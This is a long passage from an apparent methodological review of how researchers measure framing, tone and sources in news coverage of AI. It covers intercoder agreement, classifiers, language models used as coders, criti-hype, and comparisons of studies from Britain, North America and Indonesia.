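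When a category is rare, a study that reports only percentage agreement between coders can look much more reliable than it is. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) recoded texts from 14 published political science studies and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for any number of coders. In the four studies where the category was rare, the three coders agreed on more than 85% of the texts but had an alpha below 0.45. Some studies don't even report percentage agreement. Matthes reviewed 131 framing studies published between 1990 and 2005 in *What's in a Frame?* and found that insufficient reporting of reliability was one of the main problems.

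Training and discussion greatly improve agreement between coders. Kappa for the two mpox coders rose from 0.57 in the first round to 0.84 in the second. But the second set of codes may not have been closer to the truth, because two people who have talked through their differences may have picked up the same habits. Comparing their codes with those of a third coder who had only the codebook would be a better test.

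Some disagreement between coders may be impossible to remove. For *The Media Frames Corpus*, Card, Boydstun and colleagues (2015) had 19 students code thousands of American news articles using 15 broad framing categories, such as "Economic" and "Morality". Two students who coded the same Denver Post editorial on immigration agreed exactly on which passages were economic, but one read the first paragraph as about policy and the other as about public opinion. The students' averages ranged from 2.0 to 3.7 frames per article. Card and colleagues treat much of this disagreement as useful information, since readers presumably differ in the same way.

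### Frames fixed in advance, and frames built from parts

Semetko and Valkenburg, in *Framing European Politics* (2000), took from earlier research five frames that they expected to find in news on almost any subject: conflict, human interest, economic consequences, morality and responsibility. Their coders answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each story, such as "Does the story contain any moral message?" The researchers dropped two questions that didn't fit with the rest, then averaged the remaining answers for each frame to give every story a score between 0 and 1 on that frame.

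This approach is good for comparisons because it uses the same frames everywhere. In Dutch news from 1997, the most serious newspaper scored 0.62 on the responsibility frame and the most sensationalist one scored 0.45. A researcher could compare coverage of AI with coverage of vaccines or nuclear power in the same way.

Coders can't find a frame that isn't on the list. An article that treats AI as inevitable, so that the only question is how fast to adopt it, doesn't clearly fit any of the five. The questions can also work poorly on a new subject. A high responsibility score meant that the story held the government responsible for a problem or for solving it, so a story that blamed OpenAI alone for a security breach would score low. Semetko and Valkenburg also reported that coders agreed 92% to 100% of the time, but didn't correct for chance agreement. The morality frame hardly ever appeared,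 and two coders who answered "no" to every morality question without reading the stories would have agreed perfectly.

Drawing up a new list for each subject avoids the first problem, but Matthes and Kohring (2008) warn in *The Content Analysis of Media Frames* that researchers may extract their own frames instead of the media's, because they tend to find what they are looking for. They suggest that coders record simpler things than whole frames: the topic, the main actor, who gets the credit for benefits and the blame for risks, and whether the article is positive or negative about the technology. Software then groups similarly coded articles, and the researchers interpret each group as a frame.

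The researchers tested this method on 1,000 New York Times articles about biotechnology. Software merged the most similar groups of articles step by step, and the researchers measured how mixed the groups became. For 1992 to 1996, going from four groups to three raised the measure of mixing by 105, but going from three to two raised it by 210, so they kept three groups. In the largest, which they named "Economic Prospect", 92% of the articles had a business as the main actor and 71% contained a positive judgement. For 1997 to 2001 they kept six groups, including a new one about genetically modified food.

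The method is attractive for studying company influence because it can show whether business actors, benefits and praise tend to appear together, but it involves more judgement than the use of software implies. In the later period, the jump that settled the number of groups was only from 40 to 69, so the six frames are less secure than the earlier three. The largest of the six had no causes and hardly any moral evaluations, so it is doubtful whether it is a frame at all. The analysis also excluded codes that appeared in 5% of articles or fewer, so it could miss a new criticism while it was still rare. The simpler codes should be easier to agree on, but the check on the American articles covered only ten of them.

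### Topic models and trained classifiers

Researchers can use a topic model when they have too many articles to categorize by hand, such as a million. This software finds sets of words that often occur together in the articles, without any categories decided beforehand. The researcher then names each set. For example, the researcher might name the set "artist, copyright, lawsuit, training" "copyright".

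Eisele, Heidenreich and colleagues (2023) point out in *Capturing a News Frame* that a topic model responds to which words occur together and can't separate frames from issues. The same words could belong to a story about theft or to one about lawsuits holding back progress. They compared three kinds of software with hand coding, using Austrian newspapers' coverage of the European Union. Software trained on hand-coded examples did best, and topic models came second. Topic models that start from a researcher's keywords did so badly that Eisele and colleagues called them unfit for frame analysis.

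*Topic modeling for frame analysis* (2022) defends the use of topic models, arguing that topics can stand in for frames if the researcher defines frames as connections between concepts, uses articles on a single theme and checks that the topics work as frames. *News Frame Analysis* describes a further step, in which software groups related topics into larger "packages". The single-theme condition is hard to meet for AI, because news about it covers medicine, schools and the stock market. When Nguyen and Hekman (2022) clustered AI news by its vocabulary, they got "frames" like "AI & Healthcare", and Ryazanov and colleagues object that these are mostly topics.

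A classifier learns from articles that people have already coded, then applies the same categories to new ones. The Media Frames Corpus made this possible on a large scale. In *A Systematic Media Frame Analysis of 1.5 Million New York Times Articles*, Kwak, An and Ahn (2020) trained a classifier on about 11,000 articles from the corpus and used it to assign one main frame to each article in their collection. On test articles, it scored 71 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall.

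Those test articles came from the same corpus, which covers immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage. The classifier put 58% of New York Times articles about baseball under "Cultural identity". Words typical of the articles it put under "Public opinion" include "scored", "yards" and "derby", so some of those are probably match reports. A classifier trained without any articles about AI could make similar mistakes on articles about chatbots, and its score on articles about smoking wouldn't reveal them.

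Even a good classifier can give a badly wrong estimate of how common a frame is. Suppose 200 of 1,000 articles (20%) use a frame, and a classifier is right 85% of the time whether or not the frame is present. It correctly flags 170 of the 200, but it also wrongly flags 120 of the other 800. It reports the frame in 290 articles (29%), and about four in ten of those are mistakes. The 120 false positives outnumber the 30 missed articles because many more articles lack the frame than use it.

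Classifier errors also distort comparisons between groups of stories. If 30% of stories based on company announcements carry a frame and 10% of other stories do, the same classifier would produce figures of 36% and 22%, shrinking the gap from 20 points to 14. A researcher who knows both error rates can correct a measured 29% to the true 20% by calculating (29 − 15) ÷ (85 − 15). But this works only if the error rates are the same for every kind of story. If the classifier makes more errors on promotional language, it can produce a difference between the two groups that doesn't exist.

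### Frame semantics and tone scores

Ryazanov and colleagues used frame semantics, an approach from linguistics in which "frame" has the narrower meaning of a typical situation with a set of roles. In the sentence "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the word "warning" calls up a frame named *Warning*. The artists fill the role of speaker, and the use of AI-generated images is the topic. The researchers used software to label the frames and roles in about 49,000 sentences that mention AI, then compared how often each occurred before and after ChatGPT's launch.

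The software's output shows whether AI appears as a tool that someone uses or as something that acts by itself, which a topic model can't show. Researchers can also read the sentences behind each number. But the software analyzed only sentences that named AI, one at a time, so it missed any that referred to the technology as "it". It also can't follow an argument across a paragraph, and it may pick up the word "warnings" from a columnist who is dismissing the warnings about AI as nonsense.

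Tone is simpler to define than a frame. The easiest way to measure it is to count the words in a text that appear on lists of positive and negative words, then subtract one count from the other. Eisele and colleagues note that a list built for one kind of text often works badly on another. In AI news, this method may count "intelligence" as positive when it is only part of the subject's name, or "risk" and "threat" as negative when they appear in an advertisement for security software.

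Human coders also find it hard to agree on tone. For *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026), a study of news about a measles outbreak in Bangladesh, two coders judged 153 items, mostly headlines. When they could choose positive, neutral or negative, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.37. They mostly disagreed about whether headlines on the official response were positive or neutral. With only two categories, kappa rose to 0.78. Coders face much the same difficulty when a reporter passes on a company announcement without comment, so a claim that most AI coverage is "positive" may depend on how coders classified plain launch reports.

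A positive article and a negative one can also share a frame, even though a tone score would put them at opposite ends of the scale. Card and colleagues give the example of same-sex marriage, which supporters and opponents may both try to make the public see as an issue of law, or of ethics.

### Language models as coders

The newest method is to give the codebook to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and have it identify the frames in an article. This requires no hand-coded examples, and the model can code thousands of articles quickly. Kunjar and colleagues tested this method on their mpox articles, alongside older software that they had trained on a few hundred hand-coded ones. Naïve Bayes counts words and ignores their order, while DeBERTa is a smaller language model that sorts text but doesn't write it. The table gives kappa for deciding whether an article is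 mainly about mpox and for finding its frames.

| Coder | Relevance | Frames |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, first round | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Two people, second round | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Naïve Bayes | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| DeBERTa | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.63 |

The figures for people compare the two coders with each other, and the figures for software compare it with the first coder's final answers. Every method could identify whether an article was about mpox, and counting words did this better than any of the three large language models. Finding frames was much harder. Claude did about as well as people did in their first round, but no software came close to people who had discussed their disagreements. The two weaker language models, Llama and GPT-OSS, also marked frames as present too often, which inflates totals, as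 in the 29% example.

Those language models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones seem to do better. Nakamura and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. On the seven tasks where people agreed most, the average alpha between people was 0.61, and the alpha between each model and people ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 for all but the oldest model. On the other seven tasks, the average between people was 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The models also tended to disagree with each other about the texts that divided people.

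The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The coders in Nakamura and colleagues' study had no training on the tasks and weren't allowed to discuss them, so they resemble the mpox coders in their first round. Together, the results suggest that a good language model can match a careful person working alone from a codebook, but they don't show that it can match a trained team. The 2026 tests also used political texts and covered one yes-or-no category at a time, which is easier than finding seven frames in a long article.

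A better codebook may matter more than the choice of coder. For one task, Nakamura and colleagues replaced vague instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement between human coders (alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached similar levels. When texts remain ambiguous, they recommend reporting a range. If 35 of 100 stories are clearly favourable and another 20 could go either way, the favourable share is between 35% and 55%.

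Taking a majority vote among several language models is a limited safeguard, because the models learned from much of the same text. *Conflict or Strategy?* (2026) compared three models on French political headlines. All three gave the same answer about 80% to 85% of the time on what a party was doing, but only 53% of the time on moral judgements. Moral meaning is one of Entman's four functions of framing, so the low agreement on it is a serious weakness for framing research. Small changes to the instructions can also change the answers, and a researcher could keep rewording the instructions until the result looked right.

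A language model may also be biased when it judges news about the company that made it, as when a researcher asks ChatGPT to assess coverage of OpenAI. None of these studies tested for this. One simple check would be to swap the company names in a sample of articles and see whether the model's judgments change.

### One story coded three ways

Consider this invented report:

> Northlight released its Beacon 3 model on Tuesday and called it the most capable office assistant ever built. The company said Beacon 3 can do a week of bookkeeping in an hour. Its chief executive warned that millions of clerks could lose their jobs and urged governments to prepare. An accountants' union objected that nobody outside Northlight had tested the model. The company put its error rate at 4%.

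A person coding the story by hand might decide that the problem is job losses, the cause is a powerful new technology and the remedy is government action. A second coder might focus on the union and decide that the problem is an untested claim. The codebook would need a rule for choosing between these readings. The mpox coders, for example, looked only for frames that were explicitly present. That rule would favor the job-loss frame, because the story explicitly states that frame's remedy.

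A simple word list might count "capable" as positive and "warned", "lose", "objected" and "error" as negative. With four negative words and one positive, the story is scored as negative.

A language model could reasonably classify the story as favourable to Northlight, because four of the five sentences rest on the company's own statements and even the warning about jobs implies that the product works. If asked whether the story warns of harm from AI, the same model could also answer yes. One study could therefore classify the story as critical coverage and another as publicity for the company, without either being mistaken.

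### Origin and accuracy

*News framing* (2005) describes framing as a process that runs from the production of news through its content to how people use it. Content analysis covers only the middle stage. The job-loss frame in the Northlight story, for example, might have come from the chief executive's prepared remarks, a reporter who asked about jobs, or an editor who had read a government forecast. The published words would be the same in each case, so better coding of the article wouldn't identify the source. Comparing the article with the press release can narrow down the possibilities.

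The frame might also be correct. An enthusiastic article saying Beacon 3 can do a week of bookkeeping in an hour is accurate if the product can do that, and even a neutral article that repeats the figure is misleading if it can't. Coders and software would give each article the same code whether or not the claim was true, unless someone had tested the product and told them the result.

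## Whether AI coverage is favourable: studies of frames and tone

Most researchers who studied AI news from before ChatGPT found more praise than criticism. Findings on later coverage conflict, partly because researchers sampled different outlets and partly because few compared AI news with news on other topics.

### Before ChatGPT

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) covers the longest period, 30 years of New York Times articles ending in 2016. Fast and Horvitz extracted the mentions of AI and paid online workers to rate them. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones. Hopes for AI in healthcare and education grew, but so did worries about ethics, jobs and losing control of the technology. An average of the two trends could show almost no change.

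In 2019, Ching-Hua Chuan, Wan-Hsiu Sunny Tsai and Su Yeon Cho studied fewer than 1,000 American newspaper articles about AI. Piper and Pearman point out in *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) that early studies like this one found much more coverage of productivity and efficiency than of ethics or regulation. In their review of earlier research, Ryazanov and colleagues list six studies that found mostly positive coverage, including the one by Chuan, Tsai and Cho, and one that did not.

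Many computer scientists had the opposite impression, that coverage was negative. Nielsen recalls that Zachary Lipton, then at Carnegie Mellon University, called media coverage of AI "sensationalised crap". Garvey and Maskal (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, tested this impression with software that scores tone and found no support for a negative bias. Ryazanov and colleagues object that it is hard to tell why such software gives an article a particular score.

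*Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) is the most detailed study of the period just before ChatGPT. Three trained coders read 208 articles about AI published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Benefits dominated 46% of the articles and drawbacks 37%.

That lead depends on the Wall Street Journal, which supplied 100 of the 208 articles. Benefits dominated 58% of its articles, compared with 38% at the New York Times and 29% at the Post. If each newspaper counted equally, the lead would narrow to 42% versus 40%.

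Tone also varied with the people an article cited. Benefits dominated 71% of the 52 articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, compared with 12% of the 41 articles in which nobody cited had a stake. Among articles that cited both kinds of people, benefits dominated 46%.

This gap would be expected if company sources make coverage more favourable, and it is much too large to be due to chance. But it doesn't establish that the sources caused the tone, because a reporter covering a promising product will naturally call its developer, while one investigating a failure will look for critics. Even among articles that cited only people with a stake, costs dominated 21%, and a close reading by Vicsek and colleagues found that the journalists had added their own objections. This happened much more often at the New York Times than at the Wall Street Journal.

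Grand promises were rare in all three newspapers. Those that appeared usually took up one or two sentences and were connected to someone from the industry. Articles more often reported that AI had fallen short of earlier promises, as in a New York Times piece on the decline of IBM's Watson.

### After ChatGPT

On the 18 popular news sites that Ryazanov and colleagues sampled, the average number of AI articles per month rose from 132 in the six months before ChatGPT's launch to 842 in the six months after. The share of articles with at least one danger-related expression in a sentence about AI rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and warnings became three times as common relative to everything else in those sentences.

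Two annotators also read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones. The other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from sentences about specific uses of AI, such as email fraud and cheating in exams, but vague references to the dangers of AI also roughly doubled.

All 400 sentences came from a set that the software had already labelled as danger-related, so these figures don't show what share of all AI coverage was alarming. Danger-related expressions made up only 1.76% of everything the software labelled before the launch and 2.19% after it. The mix of outlets also changed. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the sample date from before the launch, so part of the shift could come from new outlets taking up the subject.

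Over a longer period, the change in tone looks small. Paluch's master's thesis, *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)* (2026), used word lists to score 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets. Tone became more negative by 0.031 standard deviations a year, or about a fifth of a standard deviation over the seven years. (A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between an article's score and the average.) Few readers would notice this change. Language about the future became slightly more positive over the same period.

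Paluch found no clear change in the overall trend in tone when ChatGPT came out. This conflicts less with the result from the 18 news sites than it seems to, because Paluch compared only the 30 days before and after the launch. Paluch also searched for the exact phrase "artificial intelligence", which would miss articles that mentioned only ChatGPT.

The technology press remained more enthusiastic. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) covers 22,230 articles from ten sites, including Wired and TechCrunch, up to July 2024. The tone was generally positive, but since 2022 the shares of positive and negative text have both risen, while the neutral share has fallen. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024*, a study of established American news organisations, concludes that they had moved past their early optimism. The fears it lists include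 disinformation, job losses and environmental costs.

Two studies with data from 2025 found favourable coverage. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* analysed 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025 and classified 18.3% as positive, 5.1% as negative and the rest as neutral. Two of the five main themes were share prices and market forecasts, so many of the headlines were probably about investment rather than AI's effects on people.

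The other study is by Carma, a media-monitoring company. It includes 12,000 articles published in 2025 by 500 outlets around the world, and 57% of the coverage was positive, according to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*. Coverage tended to be more positive after model launches, big conferences and investment announcements. That fits the suspicion that announcements drive favourable news, although a launch can also get good coverage because the product is good. Critical stories became more common during the year, especially those about the need for stronger safeguards and about an AI arms race. The most common fear in the coverage, that humans would lose control of AI, became more prominent as the year went on. Neither study includes 2026, so both miss the breach at Hugging Face and the launch of GPT-6 Astra.

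### AI articles against other articles

If a third of a newspaper's AI articles are negative, the newspaper may be hostile to AI, or its coverage may be negative in general. To tell which, researchers need a baseline of other articles to compare with the AI articles, and Piper and Pearman built one.

The researchers began with 48,201 articles that contained "AI" or "artificial intelligence", published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to identify the three central topics of each article, and kept the 8,924 articles that had AI among their topics. For comparison, they drew a random sample of 4,000 rejected articles, 1,000 from each region.

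Next, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the tone of every article as positive, neutral or negative. They also summarised the moral of each story in one sentence and reduced that sentence to a few keywords, such as "risk" or "progress". The researchers rotated eight versions of the instructions to limit the influence of any one wording.

In North America, 33.1% of AI articles were negative, compared with 40.8% of other articles. In the other three regions, between 12.8% and 14.7% of AI articles were negative, compared with between 14.9% and 24.5% of other articles.

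The positive and neutral shares can also be calculated from the researchers' published regression coefficients. In North America, about 25% of AI articles were positive and 42% neutral, while about 29% of the comparison articles were positive and 31% neutral. Elsewhere, between 52% and 58% of AI articles were positive.

In these North American newspapers, negative articles about AI outnumbered positive ones, which counts against the popular belief that AI coverage is favourable. But AI articles were less negative than other articles in the same newspapers, so the results also count against the belief that the press is biased against AI.

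However, the evidence against bias is weaker than the gap between 33.1% and 40.8% suggests. AI articles were less often negative mainly because they were more often neutral, and they were also slightly less often positive. The positive share minus the negative share was about −9 percentage points for AI articles and −12 for the others, a small difference.

The evidence that AI coverage is not favourable also has a gap, because counts of published articles cannot show whether companies' publicity made the coverage less negative. Without that publicity, perhaps half the AI articles would have been negative instead of a third.

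The keywords show a similar regional pattern. North American stories more often had morals about scepticism, exploitation and greed, while those from elsewhere more often had ones about development and cooperation. North American AI articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral. Once the researchers adjusted for tone, the gap fell to 5.0 points, and it stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 whichever newspaper they left out. Piper and Pearman take the drop as a sign that much of the caution reflects a generally negative style of journalism.

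The adjustment can't show this by itself, because the models' tone ratings measured how each story portrayed AI. A newspaper biased against AI in particular would publish stories that were both negative and cautionary, so adjusting for tone would shrink the gap in that case too. The argument therefore depends on the comparison articles, which have two problems.

First, the articles that weren't about AI came from the same search as the AI articles, so each either mentioned AI in passing or matched by accident, as stories about Air India did. This usefully keeps the two groups similar in subject and length, but the non-AI articles aren't a sample of ordinary news, so we can learn little from them about how the same newspapers cover crime or war.

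The second problem seems more serious. Both versions of the tone question asked how the story represented AI. That question makes no sense for an article about an airline, so the models may have rated the story as a whole. For an article that mentions AI once, they may have rated only that mention. The 40.8% could therefore mix negativity about the world with negativity about AI. Asking for the overall tone of the articles in both groups would be an easy fix.

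The regional comparison also rests on few outlets. The Wall Street Journal supplied 39% of the North American AI articles. China is represented by the South China Morning Post and the state-owned China Daily, whose positive tone may reflect government policy on AI. Still, the regional difference probably isn't a product of this one method. Muhammad Ittefaq and colleagues compared coverage in 12 countries in 2025 using older kinds of software and, according to Piper and Pearman, also found more negativity in North America than in other regions.

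### Why the studies disagree

The studies that report shares of positive and negative coverage are hard to reconcile at first sight.

| Study | Texts | Period | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 articles, three US newspapers | July 2021 – June 2022 | 46% | 37% |
| Piper and Pearman, North America | 2,832 articles, four newspapers | January 2022 – September 2024 | about 25% | 33% |
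| Piper and Pearman, other regions | 6,092 articles, eight outlets | January 2022 – September 2024 | 52–58% | 13–15% |
| *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* | 20,581 headlines | August 2024 – July 2025 | 18% | 5% |
| Carma, via Middle East AI News | 12,000 articles, 500 outlets | 2025 | 57% | not given |

Much of the difference comes from the choice of outlets. A reader of the Washington Post and a reader of the Times of India could form opposite impressions of how the media treat AI, each accurate for the newspaper they read. Carma's sample covers 37 countries, so its 57% figure is closer to the results from outside North America than to those from within it.

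An outlet's politics may also affect its tone, but the evidence is mixed. Virginia Tech's *How certain media talks about artificial intelligence* (2023) describes a study of more than 7,500 American articles from May 2019 to May 2021, in which liberal-leaning outlets were more negative about AI. The three newspapers in the 2021–2022 sample fit that pattern. But *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) describes research on this question as mixed, and Paluch found that tone fell at about the same rate in left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets.

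The subject of an article also affects its tone. *Reporting of screening and diagnostic AI* found that stories about AI in medical diagnosis were mostly positive, far more so than AI news in general, and that very few discussed ethical or legal problems. In the North American articles that Piper and Pearman studied, coverage of healthcare, finance and computer chips was more favourable than coverage of politics, law and entertainment. A sample with many stock market reports will therefore look more favourable than one with many election stories, even if every reporter has the same opinion of AI.

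Garvey and Maskal found no negative bias, while Ryazanov and colleagues found growing negativity. Timing explains part of the conflict, since the first study came out in 2020, well before ChatGPT. Garvey and Maskal also measured whether coverage was negative, whereas Ryazanov and colleagues measured whether it had become more negative. Mostly positive coverage can become considerably more negative without becoming hostile.

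*Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines* found that American headlines on all subjects became more negative between 2000 and 2019. If that trend continued, the small decline that Paluch measured in AI news may only reflect the change in news overall. This is a plausible guess rather than a result, because the two studies overlap by only two years.

### Favourable without being positive

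Tone may be the wrong thing to measure, because a story can help AI developers without praising them, for example by treating the spread of AI as unstoppable. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in the New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023. They found that reporters wrote about power struggles and compared AI to nuclear weapons rather than simply hyping it, but presented its arrival as inevitable. Magalhães argues in the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* that this served the interests of big technology companies, because it left little room for people who wanted to resist.

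The choice of topics can have a similar effect, since a how-to article about ChatGPT can bring customers to OpenAI even if its tone is neutral. Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News*, sorted 3,560 articles from July 2023 to February 2024 by topic. The largest group, with 1,089 articles, was about using AI at work, and another 632 articles were about new products and how to use them. Job losses came up but weren't a dominant subject.

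Criti-hype, criticism that turns promoters' claims about a technology into warnings, is the hardest case for tone scores. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word in a 2021 essay, complaining that such critics rarely ask whether the invention works. Their warnings give them a dramatic subject and also back up the promoters' claims about how powerful the product is.

The argument has more force when the companies issue the warnings themselves. A warning that a product could put millions of people out of work implies that it can do their jobs. Readers tend to discount boasts, but they may discount a warning less because it seems to go against the company's interest. Reporters who would demand evidence for a promised benefit may also repeat a frightening prediction without asking for any, because repeating it feels like holding the company to account. And debate about future catastrophe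 takes attention away from ordinary complaints, such as that a chatbot makes things up or that its maker used other people's work without paying.

AI developers have given such warnings for years:

- In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2, saying that people might misuse it. Newspapers around the world covered a system that few people would otherwise have heard of. OpenAI released the full version that November.
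- In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- In May 2025, Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Anthropic was selling AI to the employers of those workers.

A tone score would probably count most stories about these warnings as negative, which can be misleading. For example, one sentence in the data that Ryazanov and colleagues collected reports that Google's chief executive had declared a "code red" over the threat that ChatGPT posed to Google's search business. The sentence describes a threat, but it is also good publicity for OpenAI because it presents ChatGPT as a serious competitor to Google.

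The same problem affects the study of story morals. Piper and Pearman counted "safety", "security" and "trust" as cautionary keywords. A story about a company announcing a new safety feature could easily have one of those as its moral, and would then count as caution about AI.

Not all negative coverage is criti-hype, though. In the articles from 2021 and 2022, the most common criticism was that AI didn't work well enough, which contradicts the sales pitch. More than half the articles mentioned AI's shortcomings, while only five of the 208 mentioned massive job losses and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity. Vague warnings about the dangers of AI became more common after ChatGPT's release, and these fit Vinsel's complaint better.

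Researchers could ask separately whether each story accepts the company's account of what the product can do and whether it treats the result as good or bad. A story may be criti-hype if it accepts the account and calls the result terrible, but not if it rejects the account, whatever its tone.

### Replies to the criti-hype argument

People who warn about AI may believe what they say. Altman wrote in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and he had no product to promote. But a sincere warning can still work as publicity.

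Whether the warnings are accurate matters more. Vinsel's complaint was about inflated claims, so a correct warning about a real ability isn't criti-hype. In 2019, fears that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce deceptive text seemed exaggerated to many. Four years later, fraud and cheating with AI-written text were among the main dangers in the news. The Hugging Face breach in July 2026 was a real event. A journalist who had dismissed every warning as marketing would have served readers badly. As AI systems become more capable, the charge of criti-hype needs more evidence than it did in 2021 and has to be checked claim by claim.

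Warnings can also hurt the companies that issue them, because they make regulation more likely and may put off customers and voters. Makers of cars or medicines don't usually advertise by saying that their products might kill everyone. In May 2023, Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing system that would have covered OpenAI's own products.

Sceptics answer that a large company can afford a licence more easily than a small rival, and that asking for rules in general commits a company to little. Time reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI law while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. This shows that the company, like most, wanted some rules and opposed others, but not that the warnings were insincere. A better test of sincerity is whether a company supports a specific, burdensome rule aimed at the danger it describes, because publicity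 alone would not be a good reason to do that.

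## Who is quoted in AI coverage: counts of sources

Researchers count the sources in news articles about AI to find out where the claims came from, since an article's tone doesn't reveal this. These counts are the basis for the common description of AI news as "industry-led". They are also the most direct evidence for the first part of the suspicion about industry influence, that AI developers supply the material.

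To count sources, a researcher lists every source in a sample of articles and classifies each by affiliation, such as industry, academia, government, advocacy group or member of the public. Some researchers also record what prompted each story, such as a product launch or a court ruling. This is useful because a company announcement can prompt a story that quotes nobody from the company.

The results depend on what the researcher counts. Suppose six out of ten articles quote the same chief executive and nobody else, while the other four each quote three professors who appear nowhere else. Industry is a source in 60% of the articles, but it accounts for six of the 18 source appearances (33%) and only one of the 13 unique sources (8%). All three figures are correct, and a newspaper could report any of them as industry's share of AI news.

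### The Oxford study

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), the source of the "industry-led" finding, analysed eight months of AI coverage in six British outlets. Wolfson College, Cambridge's *Making Robots Public* (2019) lists the outlets as the Telegraph, the Mail, the Guardian, HuffPost, the BBC and the UK edition of Wired. The sample contained 760 articles, according to Silicon Republic's *Should we believe the hype*.

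In the study, nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements, and 33% of the unique sources came from industry. That was almost twice academia's share and six times the government's, which implies about 17% for academia and 5% or 6% for government. Industry was the largest single group, but two-thirds of the sources came from elsewhere, a fact that people who cite the study often omit.

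The 33% figure is easy to misquote, partly because the university misstated it in its own press release. The release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2018), gives it as the share of articles "based on industry sources", which is a different quantity.

The 60% figure covers much more than AI developers. The study included articles that merely mentioned AI, and the products in them ranged from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots. One of the six outlets was a technology magazine, which routinely covers new products. The figure is good evidence that businesses prompted most of the stories mentioning AI, but weaker evidence about companies like OpenAI.

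According to the press release, 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk. In March of that year, Musk had called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, so some of the industry presence in the coverage may have been alarming rather than promotional.

Brennen pointed out that newsrooms had been cutting specialist science and technology reporters. That would fit Gandy's economic logic, since a general reporter with only an hour can use an executive's prepared comments more quickly than they can find an independent expert. The study's harsher conclusion, that coverage often amplified companies' self-interested claims, is based on a reading of the articles, not on the source count.

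### Counts from 2024

*Concentrated, Corporate, and Camouflaged* (Tuasikal, 2024) adapted the Oxford categories to 777 articles that five Indonesian news sites published between January and June 2024. Of 1,025 sources, 570 came from business (55.6%), 168 from government (16.4%), 134 from academia (13.1%), 110 from the public (10.7%) and 43 from advocacy groups (4.2%). The AI industry was the subject of 58.9% of the articles, almost the same share as in Britain six years earlier, though the two studies sorted topics differently.

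Liputan6.com has a large effect on the total because it published 309 of the articles and 67% of its sources came from business, compared with 49% at both Detik.com and Kompas.com. Government sources equalled or slightly outnumbered business ones at the two smallest sites in the sample, but those sites together published only 53 articles.

The academic share in Indonesia overstates how often reporters consulted academics. A quarter of the sources at Kompas.com were academics or other experts, but they wrote opinion pieces and did not appear in news articles. One law professor wrote 11 of the 18 pieces. Detik.com had the most sources from advocacy groups, and members of one group, ICT Watch, wrote five of its 11 opinion pieces. One of them told Tuasikal that he got published through a direct connection to Detik's deputy editor. Counting opinion writers the same way as people quoted in news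 stories makes reporting look more varied than it is.

*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) found an even higher industry share. In New York Times coverage from January to March, 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. Barakat works for The Maybe, a firm concerned with the politics of technology, and doesn't state how many articles the sample contained.

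| Study | Coverage | What it counted | From industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and colleagues | Six UK outlets, eight months, published 2018 | Unique sources | 33% |
| Barakat | New York Times, January–March 2024 | People quoted | 67% |
| Tuasikal | Five Indonesian sites, January–June 2024 | Sources quoted or referred to | 56% |

These figures do not show that industry's share doubled between 2018 and 2024, because they come from different outlets and count different things. Barakat's category is also broad. One article in the sample reported that a judge had dismissed a lawsuit by X, Musk's social media company, against a group that studies hate speech. A source from X in that story would count towards the 67%, although the story has little to do with AI and the company lost.

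Tuasikal also cites American figures of 64.7% for business sources, 29.1% for scientists and 23.6% for experts outside science. These add up to 117%, so they can't be shares of all sources. They are probably the shares of articles that cited each group, and they aren't comparable with Oxford's 33%.

### Names in the Canadian press

In *Entraîner l'actualité*, Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues (2023) used software to find the names of people and organisations in 7,244 articles about AI that four Canadian newspapers and the magazine Maclean's published between 2012 and 2021. They also interviewed 14 journalists.

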